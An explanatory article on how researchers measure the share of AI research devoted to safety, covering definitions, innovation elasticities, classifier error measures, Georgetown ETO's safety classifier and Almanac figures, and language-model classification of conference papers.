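# Measuring how much AI research is about safety: classifiers, patents and innovation elasticities

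## Why anyone counts safety research, and what the counts are for

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. It includes studying how a model arrives at its answers and attacking a model to expose its weaknesses. Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, whether or not that is its stated aim. Several groups have tried to measure how research divides between the two, using papers, company publications and computing power. The simplest result is the percentage of research that is about safety. A harder question is how much that percentage changes when someone spends money or changes a rule to shift it. Economists have studied similar questions in medicine, energy and industrial automation.

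### Rate and direction

Economists separate the rate of research (how much of it people do) from its direction (what it is about). Doubling a country's science budget raises the rate, while moving a tenth of the budget from one field to another changes the direction and can leave the rate unchanged. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) illustrates the difference with the chemistry of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. The same advances led to synthetic fertilisers, which greatly raised crop yields, and to the large-scale production of explosives, which killed millions of people. Measuring only the amount of chemistry research would have missed these effects, which mattered most.

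The direction of research is hard to control because scientists in universities and non-profit institutes largely choose their own topics. According to *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016), officials who want different research usually change the incentives for each kind and let scientists respond. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study how scientists responded to grants reserved for particular topics, and found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change topic even slightly. The paper also reports that these grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost.

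Economists disagree about whether governments should try to steer research. Most accept public support for research as a whole, but many think the market should decide how to divide it, and governments have a long record of backing the wrong technologies. Acemoglu takes a middle position, arguing that firms and scientists are best placed to experiment but that their incentives can be systematically skewed, for instance when a technology harms people who neither buy nor sell it. Prestige can also distort the direction of research. Acemoglu suggests that many researchers in digital technology most admire algorithms that match human performance, and that this pulls effort towards automation and away from tools that complement workers. Acemoglu leaves prestige out of the calculations because it is hard to tell from outside whether a research community's enthusiasm is a fad.

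People who want to steer AI research towards safety fear that more capable systems will cause catastrophic harm, up to a permanent loss of human control, before anyone knows how to prevent it. They also argue that competing developers have too little reason to pay for prevention, since others would suffer most of the harm.

Their proposals often take the form of a share. Gan (2026) collects several in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing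 power, perhaps 25 percent, to safety research. Knowing how far the world is from any of these targets requires measuring the current share.

Others count for more modest reasons. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classified papers from three large machine learning conferences to give its authors an overview of the field, so that they could decide which research to prioritise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own use of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* so that the public and governments could see more of what happens inside such companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) has an openly partisan motive. Its author thinks the share should be very high, and wanted to measure it before arguing about what it should be.

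### The safety share and the choices behind it

The safety share is the fraction of AI outputs in a corpus that are labelled as AI safety in a given period. A corpus is the set of papers, posts or patents used to compute the share. If 1,000 AI papers appeared in a year and 20 of them were labelled as safety, the safety share for that year was 2 percent. Published shares differ almost entirely because of three decisions made before the share is calculated.

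One question is what counts as safety research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs to the field, so its staff wrote their own definition. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that they made it very broad to cover the many concepts people commonly link to safety and security. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* therefore includes clusters of papers on algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from. Someone who used "safety" only for threats to human survival would exclude fairness and gender bias and get a lower share from the same papers. The broader usage is fairly recent, and according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds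 little research*, some people in the field criticise it and others welcome it.

The denominator matters at least as much. ETO put safety at about two percent of all AI research, while 44.6 percent of the papers in the corpus behind *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) are "pure safety" papers. These figures do not conflict, because the second corpus contains only papers about AI safety or AI ethics. Of its 6,442 papers, 2,874 count as "pure safety" because they matched keywords from a safety list and none from an ethics list.

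Public corpora leave out unpublished work, and companies may withhold safety and capability research at different rates. In the discussion under *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one commenter argues that leading companies rarely release research that would improve their best models, though many still publish commercially useful safety work. If that is right, a count of company publications overstates the safety share, because the unpublished papers are mostly about capability. But Semafor points out that some safety research also never becomes a public paper, which lowers the measured share, so the net effect is unknown.

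A safety share also depends on the unit counted. A count of papers gives the same weight to a short note by one student and a year's work by thirty people. Counting computing power avoids that problem but can understate work that needs little of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's 6 percent estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Gan notes that the figure depends on best-effort labels for that single week. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, says Anthropic warned against reading the figure as a measure of total effort, since safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. An imaginary company could have 30 percent of its researchers on safety, use 6 percent of its research computing power for it and devote half of its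 published papers to it. All three would be correct safety shares, but only the computing share could be compared with a pledge about computing power.

### The innovation elasticity

A share describes one moment. To choose a policy, a funder also needs to know how research responds, and economists express that as an elasticity: the percentage change in output for a one percent change in funding, price or some other incentive. For funding, the formula is

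elasticity = (change in ln output) / (change in ln funding)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that funding for safety research rises by 50 percent and the number of safety papers rises by 20 percent. The elasticity is ln 1.2 / ln 1.5, or 0.182 / 0.405, which is about 0.45.

Dividing the plain percentages would give 0.40, which is close, but the result depends on the direction of the change. If the same change is reversed, so that funding falls by a third and papers by a sixth, the plain percentages give 0.50. Logarithms give 0.45 in both directions.

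With an elasticity of 0.45, each extra dollar pays for fewer papers than the last. In the example, the number of papers per dollar falls by a fifth. If the same elasticity held for larger changes, doubling the funding would produce about 37 percent more papers, and doubling the number of papers would take nearly five times the funding.

All of this assumes the money caused the whole increase. If safety papers would have grown by 10 percent anyway, the funding accounts for only about a 9 percent rise on top of that, and the elasticity drops to 0.21. A paper count also doesn't measure safety itself. Gan defines safety knowledge by how much it reduces the danger of a catastrophe, and explicitly not by publications.

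The best policy can depend on the size of an elasticity. Gan models an AI company that needs more computing power for safety research, and asks whether it should come from capability research or from paying customers. Gan assumes, but does not estimate, an elasticity of one half between the computing power given to capability research and the pace of that research. Halving the computing power then cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was. In Gan's scenario, capability research would otherwise take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts. The cut delays this by only 4.1 months, partly because the company's total computing power keeps growing. A lower elasticity would shorten the delay and make capability research a more attractive source of computing power. Changing the elasticity can reverse the paper's conclusion about where the computing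 power should come from.

The 0.45 in the worked example concerns safety output alone. It does not show whether research as a whole has turned towards safety, because capability research may respond to the same money. Capability papers fall if safety teams hire researchers away from capability teams, and they rise if safety grants pay for work that also makes models better. The elasticity of the ratio of safety to capability output takes this into account. It equals the elasticity of safety output minus the elasticity of capability output, both with respect to the same funding. Take a field that starts with 100 safety papers and 2,000 capability papers, a safety share of 4.8 percent. Funding rises by 50 percent and safety papers go to 120, as before:

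| Capability papers afterwards | Elasticity of safety output | Elasticity of the ratio | Safety share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 5.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 5.7% |
| 2,400 | 0.45 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 2,600 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 4.4% |

In the last row, the funder has paid for 20 more safety papers, but safety's share of the field has fallen. Whether that is a success depends on why the funder wanted more safety research. The first elasticity is enough for a funder who thinks safety knowledge is useful in itself, but one who thinks safety has to keep up with capability needs the second.

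### Why every output needs a label

Both elasticities require counts of safety papers before and after a change, with separate counts for each year and for each group of researchers whose funding rose or fell. A random sample labelled by hand would be enough to estimate safety's overall share of the field, but not these separate counts. If safety is two percent of the field, a sample of 1,000 papers contains about 20 safety papers, which is far too few to divide among all those years and groups. Researchers are therefore interested in classifiers, which are programs that label every paper automatically.

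The ratio also requires a count of capability research. Most studies treat everything that isn't safety research as capability research, including, for example, a paper that applies an old algorithm to hospital records. Economists have had an easier time with car patents, which they could sort into clean and dirty engines. In AI, the boundary between safety and capability is in doubt. AI Futures Project expects that most research will be a mixture of the two and that regulators would find it very difficult to separate them. Its proposal mostly avoids the problem by requiring companies to publish whatever they do with the computing power set aside for safety, so that any capability gains also go to their competitors. That might work for enforcement, but it doesn't give economists separate counts of safety and capability research.

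Any labelling method makes mistakes, and four standard measures describe them. Imagine 100 AI papers. An expert reads all of them and finds that 10 are about safety by the study's definition. A classifier then labels the same papers:

| | Classifier label: safety | Classifier label: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: safety | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Expert: not safety | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

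**Precision** is the fraction of papers labelled safety that are about safety, here 8 of 12, or 67 percent. **Recall** is the fraction of true safety papers that the classifier finds, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The **false-positive rate** is the fraction of non-safety papers wrongly labelled safety, here 4 of 90, or 4.4 percent. Readers can easily confuse this rate with the share of safety labels that are wrong, which is 4 of 12, or 33 percent. That share is much higher because non-safety papers outnumber safety papers nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false labels. The measured safety share is 12 percent, while the true share is 10 percent.

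**Cohen's kappa** measures how well two labellers agree once chance is taken out. The expert and the classifier agree on 94 papers, which sounds impressive until one considers a classifier that never labels anything as safety. It would agree with the expert on 90. To correct for this, kappa compares the observed agreement with what two labellers would reach if each handed out the same number of labels at random. The expert labels 10 percent of papers as safety and the classifier 12 percent, so by chance they would both choose "safety" for 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2 percent of papers and both choose "not safety" for 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 80.4 percent, and

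kappa = (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The classifier that never uses the safety label scores 0. A common rule of thumb treats values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs are a matter of opinion. Kappa also depends on how rare the category is. If both labellers had applied the safety label to half of the 100 papers, the same 94 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.88.

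None of the four measures can show that a definition is good. Two readers can reach a kappa of 1 whether they both count every fairness paper as safety or both exclude them all, but the share of papers they report as safety may be very different in the two cases.

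## Georgetown's classifier and the two-percent estimate

ETO's two percent is the best-known estimate of safety's share of AI research. ETO is part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. Semafor notes that CSET has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a major advocate of AI safety. But ETO publishes its definition, method and error rates, so outsiders can judge the estimate for themselves.

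### An earlier count from citation clusters

CSET had made a rougher estimate two years earlier. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. They looked for clusters of technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, including under deliberate attack. Interpretability research is the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to specify the goal in full.

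Toner and Acharya began with keywords such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" and "value learning", and left out terms like "distributional shift" that are common throughout machine learning. In 42 clusters, at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Many of these clusters covered topics that had little to do with safety, such as spelling correction or electronic health records. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and cut the list to 13. They then read titles and abstracts from a random sample of each remaining cluster, and dropped those where less than 40 percent of the papers looked relevant.

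That left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. All the clusters that were mostly AI papers held over 1.9 million papers in total, so safety accounted for about 0.8 percent of them.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Some papers in the eight clusters aren't about safety. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated fraction of relevant papers gives about 12,700 papers, or 0.7 percent. Those fractions are uncertain, because for one reward learning cluster the main text gives 81 percent and the appendix 56 percent. The estimate leaves out safety papers in other clusters. Toner and Acharya also set aside a cluster of 1,268 papers that includes the influential research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, because most of the cluster isn't technical. Adding it would have raised the share to only 0.9 percent.

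Of the papers in the eight clusters, almost 30 percent are in a single cluster on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. Another 27 percent are on reward learning, which Toner and Acharya found an awkward fit because much of that work seemed to aim at making robots more responsive to their users.

Clusters are also poorly suited to tracking a field over time. CSET had rebuilt its map by the time the study came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form.

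### What ETO counts as safety

ETO's classifier labels individual articles. Under ETO's definition, safety research focuses on making AI systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. The definition ordinarily includes:

- robustness, explainability and undesired bias
- alignment with human values and intentions, and ways of specifying goals correctly
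- monitoring, control and testing of systems in the settings where people use them
- practical measures around a system, such as training its users
- AI systems that can coordinate with people

It ordinarily excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, surveys of researchers, and arguments about what fairness should mean. It also excludes studies that measure how much safety research exists. Public policy research is "less likely" to qualify, even when it discusses safety, because it mostly concerns developers' incentives rather than the systems themselves.

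Several of the finer rules concern the boundary between safety and capability research. A new training method that makes models more accurate in general probably doesn't count as safety research, although accuracy is somewhat related to robustness. An article that stresses its benchmark gains is less likely to count. When an article's subject is unclear, labellers should assume that it falls outside the definition.

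ETO describes the definition as broad by design, but it is much broader on engineering than on consequences for society. It would cover a paper about image classifiers that fail on noisy photographs, but not one about how widespread AI might destabilise governments, because that harm is too indirect. A reader mainly worried about losing control of advanced AI would therefore find many papers in the count that seem irrelevant, and some relevant policy work missing. ETO's current list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

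### The AI classifier that sets the denominator

An article can count as safety research only if a separate classifier has labeled it as AI. The articles labeled as AI form the denominator of the safety share, and the numerator can include only articles from that group.

ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus puts the collection at over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources. That is too many to sort by hand, so CSET used arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before formal publication, and choose subject tags that editors check. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2021), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, treated six of the tags as AI: artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, multi-agent systems and robotics. They trained a language model to predict from a title and abstract whether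 a paper had any of the six. Its precision was 83 percent and its recall 85 percent. A search with CSET's own list of 100 keywords and patterns had a recall of only 43 percent on the same papers.

CSET later switched to a newer model. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reports that this model had 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall on arXiv papers, but its performance elsewhere is less certain. It recognised 81 percent of papers from top AI conferences, nearly all of which ought to count as AI research. It missed "Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference", for example. In a similar test, *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) found that a classifier trained on arXiv tags got about 73 percent of conference papers right, while one trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT models got 82 percent.

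The total depends heavily on the method. Schoeberl and colleagues applied four methods to the same 72 million publications: keywords, similarity to Wikipedia descriptions of each field, citation clusters and the arXiv-trained classifier. The totals ranged from 1.7 million AI publications with clusters to 2.7 million with the classifier or the Wikipedia method. About 5 million publications counted as AI under at least one method, but only 595,000 under all four.

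The safety share is not necessarily uncertain by the same amount, because the AI classifier's misses lower both the numerator and the denominator. The share stays the same if the classifier misses safety articles at the same rate as other AI articles, but the rates may differ. For instance, fairness studies in law or sociology journals may look less like arXiv papers than a typical computer vision paper does, which would make the measured share too low. None of these tests measured recall for safety articles separately.

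The denominator also includes much more than attempts to build better AI. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, about 10 percent of English-language AI articles have a medical application. State Grid, China's main electricity company, ranks seventh among corporate publishers in ETO's overall AI table, with 1,834 articles. Two percent is therefore safety's share of all research that studies or applies AI, and the percentage would be higher if safety were compared only with work on general capabilities.

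### How ETO labels safety articles

To collect examples of safety research, ETO staff gathered AI articles from the corpus, along with recent ones from conferences, workshops and repositories relevant to safety. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety or not. To check how consistently people applied the definition, other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles. The two sets of labels agreed 75 percent of the time.

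ETO then used weak supervision, which means training a classifier on labels from many rough rules, either in addition to or instead of labels made by hand. It wrote or adopted 83 such rules, called labelling functions. A made-up example is "if the abstract mentions adversarial attacks, label the article safety". Sixty-nine of the rules checked for particular words, patterns or dates in the title, abstract, venue or publication year. The other 14 depended on whether an article was in a group of articles with similar wording.

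No single rule has to be very good. ETO kept rules with a precision of at least 74 percent on a development set, which is data set aside for checking the rules. In that set, 99 percent of articles matched at least one rule, and the average article matched about five. The rules contradicted each other on roughly a tenth of articles.

Software from the company Snorkel combined the rules' outputs into one provisional label per article. Nobody had to read the articles first, so ETO could add 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to its 2,806. ETO trained a logistic regression on the provisional labels. This simple statistical model gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. Unlike the rules, the model can pick up other words that tend to appear in safety articles. ETO then ran the model on all the English-language AI articles in its corpus.

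ETO checked the result against hand labels in a separate validation set:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision | 73.1% |
| Recall | 79.8% |
| F1 for safety articles | 76.3% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 82.5% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for safety articles and the F1 for all other articles. The F1 for other articles must have been 88.7 percent, since they are more numerous and easier to classify correctly.

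An F1 of 76 percent is ordinary for this kind of work. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports 77 percent for CSET's cybersecurity classifier and 79 percent for its chip design classifier. But the validation figures may not hold for the whole corpus, because precision depends on how common safety articles are.

The published figures imply that safety articles made up about 31 percent of the validation set. ETO reports 75 percent agreement between labellers but no kappa, which can be roughly estimated from that share. If the 256 articles had the same mix, two people labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed on 57 percent of them. Kappa would then be about 0.42, well short of "substantial" agreement.

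By the same arithmetic, the classifier matched the hand labels on about 85 percent of validation articles. CSET's researchers matched each other less often, though the two samples may have differed in difficulty. A better model could match the staff's labels more often, but it wouldn't settle cases where informed readers disagree.

The rules that use publication year are a bigger concern for measuring growth. They make sense for classifying articles, because most safety research is recent. But if a later date makes an article more likely to get the safety label, some of the measured growth comes from the rules. ETO doesn't publish a test of how much.

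The classifier's age could have the opposite effect. Dunham and colleagues found that CSET's AI keywords worked best on papers from 2019, the year CSET wrote them, and steadily worse on older ones. Safety researchers have also changed their vocabulary since ETO introduced its classifier in 2023, and the corpus's change log lists no revision of the classifier. According to ETO's *New features*, CSET now identifies research on newer topics, such as chips and large language models, by prompting a commercial AI model, while the safety labels still come from weak supervision.

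### Three editions of the estimate

ETO publishes its results in the Research Almanac, an online dashboard covering a six-year window that moves forward with each edition. The country tables for 2019–2024 don't give the total number of safety articles or their share of AI research, but both can be calculated from the figures there. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21 percent of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. It lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, or 25 percent of all AI articles, so that total is about 1.84 million.

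| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (calculated) |
| AI articles | about 1.2 million | – | about 1.84 million (calculated) |
| Safety share | 2% | about 2% | about 3% (calculated) |
| Growth in yearly safety articles | 315% | 312% | – |
| Safety articles with a US author | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Safety articles with a Chinese author | 12% | 12% | 12% |

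The current share is therefore closer to three percent than two. Because the published percentages are rounded, it could be between 2.9 and 3.2 percent. The tables for the most-cited tenth of articles give similar totals.

The rise from two to three percent is smaller than it looks. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives a total of 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022. The 30,000 safety articles are 2.5 percent of that, so the original "2 percent" was probably just under 2.5 percent, rounded down. In the next edition, 45,000 safety articles would round to 2 percent only if there were more than 1.8 million AI articles.

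A six-year window also obscures changes from year to year. Between 2017 and 2022, yearly safety articles grew by 315 percent and yearly AI articles by 121 percent, so safety's share of a single year's output must have risen by about 88 percent. If both grew steadily, the share went from about 1.7 percent in 2017 to just over 3 percent in 2022. "Still about two percent" is a fair description of successive windows, but it suggests that safety's share was flat when it had nearly doubled in five years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports a far steeper increase at leading machine learning conferences.

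Countries differ widely. Dividing the two Almanac tables gives a safety share for each country's AI articles in 2019–2024:

| Country | Safety share | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in AI articles, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| Germany | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| China | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| India | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

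Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all five. It started from a lower share in China and India and grew fastest there. The counts alone don't show whether this growth reflects policy, funding or just the spread of topics such as explainability into applied work.

ETO's caveats matter most for comparisons like these. The Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, so China's 1.5 percent leaves out articles that have neither. If safety makes up a different share of those articles, China's true figure is different. The corpus also leaves out unpublished research, including much military and commercial work. ETO warns that the latest two years may be materially incomplete, because articles take time to reach its sources. A shortfall in the final year makes growth look slower than it was. It distorts safety's share only if safety articles arrive earlier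 or later than others, which could happen if more of them come out as preprints.

### Why the American share fell

The most striking change between editions is that the share of safety articles with an American author fell from 40 percent to 30 and then to 21, though the period covered moved by only two years. Part of that fall comes from changes in the data.

In 2025 CSET replaced its method of matching authors to organisations and countries. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports more than 3.5 million new country affiliations, and warns that some publication counts fell because of corrections. The same update removed Web of Science, a commercial database, which reduced the number of publications in the corpus by roughly 7 percent. ETO found the loss fairly even across regions and fields.

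The article counts show roughly how much the changes in data matter. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American safety articles for 2018–2023, while the current figure for 2019–2024 is 11,829. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count by about 1,100 at the Almanac's own growth rate, but the count fell by about 1,700.

Working backwards from the current data gives an American count of about 10,700 articles for 2018–2023, a fifth less than in the earlier edition. The loss of Web of Science might explain a third of the gap, and the new matching is the most likely explanation for the rest. The lower count would have made the American share 24 to 26 percent instead of 30. On this estimate, changes in the data account for roughly half to two-thirds of the latest drop, and the rest is a real shift towards other countries.

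The earlier fall, from 40 to 30 percent, is harder to explain. The total grew by 15,000 articles between those editions, while the American count grew by only about 1,500. Chinese and European shares barely moved, so the share the United States lost went either to other countries or to articles with no known country. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac explains that articles without affiliations still count in the total but may not count for any country. A growing number of them would lower every country's share. Preprints often have this problem. Schoeberl and colleagues could not identify a country for 35 percent of arXiv papers, compared with 13 percent of papers from top AI conferences.

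The American share of all AI articles fell from 18 percent in the 2017–2022 edition to 14 percent now. A proportional fall would have taken the American share of safety articles from 40 percent to 31 percent, but it fell to 21 percent. The rest of the fall must have a cause specific to safety, such as faster growth in safety research abroad or a larger proportion of safety articles with missing affiliations. The growth figures support the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

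Country data may become even less reliable. In *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, a post to an online discussion group, Najko found that only around 6 percent of Elsevier articles from 2025 had affiliations in the rebuilt version of OpenAlex, an open database of publications and one of ETO's sources. The Almanac's current window ends in 2024, so this gap can't explain the fall to 21 percent, but it could affect later editions. An economist who compared the American share across editions to judge a policy could easily mistake a change in record-keeping for a response by researchers. Recalculating the shares for all years from a single release of the data avoids part of the problem.

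### The open version of the labels

ETO can't release the Merged Academic Corpus because it contains licensed material, but ETO does release the labels for articles in OpenAlex. This dataset is called the Emerging Technology Overlay. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it has one row per publication, and its "is_ai_safety" column is true or false for publications that count as AI and empty for the rest. The labels come from the same classifiers as the Almanac's, and ETO updates the file monthly. CSET's download page says the dataset covers English-language works published after 2009.

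A researcher can use this file to calculate a yearly safety share for any country, university or group of authors in OpenAlex. Totals will differ somewhat from the Almanac's because the Almanac also draws on four other sources. The overlay gives only a yes or no for each article, not the underlying probability, so users can't make the classifier stricter or more lenient.

They can, however, measure its errors themselves. ETO's validation figures combine all years and countries, but estimating an elasticity requires comparing different years or countries. If recall rose from 70 to 80 percent and nothing else changed, the number of articles labelled as safety would rise by about 14 percent. Hand-labelling a random sample of AI articles from each year, including many that the classifier marked as not safety, would show whether recall has changed over time.

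## Language models reading conference papers

ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and assembled 83 rules to build their classifier, but a large language model can classify papers from written instructions alone. In 2026 two projects used such models to sort tens of thousands of papers from AI conferences. Both found that safety's share of accepted papers had risen far faster than its share of ETO's much broader corpus.

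### How a prompt replaces training data

The prompt names the possible classes, defines each one and gives rules for borderline cases. A program adds the title and abstract of one paper, sends everything to the model and records the reply, which contains a class and usually a sentence or two explaining the choice. To try another definition, researchers edit the prompt and run the program again, whereas ETO's staff would have to relabel articles and revise their rules.

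Language models can also use context to tell apart different meanings of a word, which a keyword search can't do. As Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?*, "alignment" can mean lining up two images or giving an AI system human values, and "bias" can be statistical or social.

Using a language model is convenient, but Halterman and Keith (2025) describe in *What is a protest anyway?* how researchers can then miss gaps in their definitions. People who label news reports by hand ask whether a labour strike counts as a protest, or how many people must take part, and researchers have to complete the definition to answer them. A language model gives a plausible answer whether or not the definition covers the case. In Halterman and Keith's simulations, a more accurate model did not remove the bias that an incomplete definition had caused.

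Even a complete definition may influence a model's answers less than its author expects. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped definitions between labels, so that the description of one kind of protest appeared under another's name. A model following the definitions would have changed its answers to match. On news reports of protests, a small Mistral model kept the original label 56 percent of the time and followed the swapped definition 11 percent of the time. A Llama model ten times the size followed the swapped definition for about a quarter of the reports. When an abstract is hard to classify, a model may likewise use the meaning of "AI safety" it learned in training instead of the definition it was given.

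*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how well nine models find toxic comments, first with only the name of the task and then with definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts. The extra material corrected only 34.8 percent of the original errors. When the researchers supplied a definition that didn't fit the data, the models changed their labels but reported the same confidence. A high confidence score therefore doesn't show that a model is applying the category as the researcher intended.

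Detailed rules can still be worth writing. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), He, Brandt and colleagues classified political events with four small models. The average F1 rose from 0.46 with label names alone to 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for confusing cases. But reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21 percent of the labels. Accuracy hardly changed, because the new errors and the new correct answers cancelled out. Such instability may make a count for one university or one group of grant holders unreliable, even if the total share stays about the same.

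Most of these experiments used models much smaller or older than the ones that classified the conference papers, and none concerned AI safety. The error rates they found don't apply to the conference paper classifications, but the same kinds of error could occur.

### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

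- AI safety, meaning advanced systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The Tracker put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class. It also gave each of them one of 17 topics and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to the paper.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
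| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share grew 25-fold, but that figure is based on only nine safety papers in 2019. With seven that year, the growth would have been 32-fold, and with eleven it would have been 20-fold. The increase since 2023 is more reliable because it starts from 101 papers. The share rose about 5.5-fold in those three years.

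The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS. This probably has little effect on the share of safety papers, since that share has been similar at all three conferences.

The Tracker lists its choice of corpus as an important limitation, because much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, and some conference submissions are rejected. It therefore describes itself as a record of how safety has entered mainstream AI research, and warns readers not to treat it as a study of the whole safety field. The Tracker also aimed to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this badly and that people sometimes contradicted one another.

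They describe the boundary between safety and its neighbouring classes as inherently fuzzy, and they revised the prompt until the results seemed fair by their own criteria. Some revision is unavoidable, but the researchers' choices can affect the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested comparisons between groups of texts that did not really differ. In 94.4 percent of these comparisons, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Fixing the prompt in advance, or reporting results from several prompts, would reduce this risk.

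The Tracker's summary of its results gives no precision, recall or kappa. Its website shows the model's reasoning for every paper labeled as safety, so readers can look for papers that were mislabeled. To find safety papers that the model missed, they would have to search the other 53,466 papers.

### Silva and Oduro's two readings

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten venues. Four general machine learning or AI conferences, including the Tracker's three, account for 76.5 percent of the papers. Three conferences on language processing account for 21.1 percent, and three on ethics and society for only 2.5 percent. The corpus excludes workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, so it may miss some work on testing models for dangerous behaviour.

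Their four classes closely resemble the Tracker's. Safety research, in their definition, aligns, interprets or secures highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Misuse includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Several rules cover cases that could go either way:

- Social bias in language models belongs to ethics, unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.
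- Interpretability research belongs to safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even when the model is a toy. Explanations meant for people affected by a decision belong to ethics.
- Attacks on language models and AI agents belong to safety. Attacks on narrow image classifiers belong to reliability.
- Training methods that preserve privacy belong to ethics, but extracting private data from a language model belongs to safety.

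The interpretability rule has a large effect. The final safety count of 2,182 papers includes 761 on interpretability, and without those, safety's share over the six years would fall from 3.1 to 2.1 percent.

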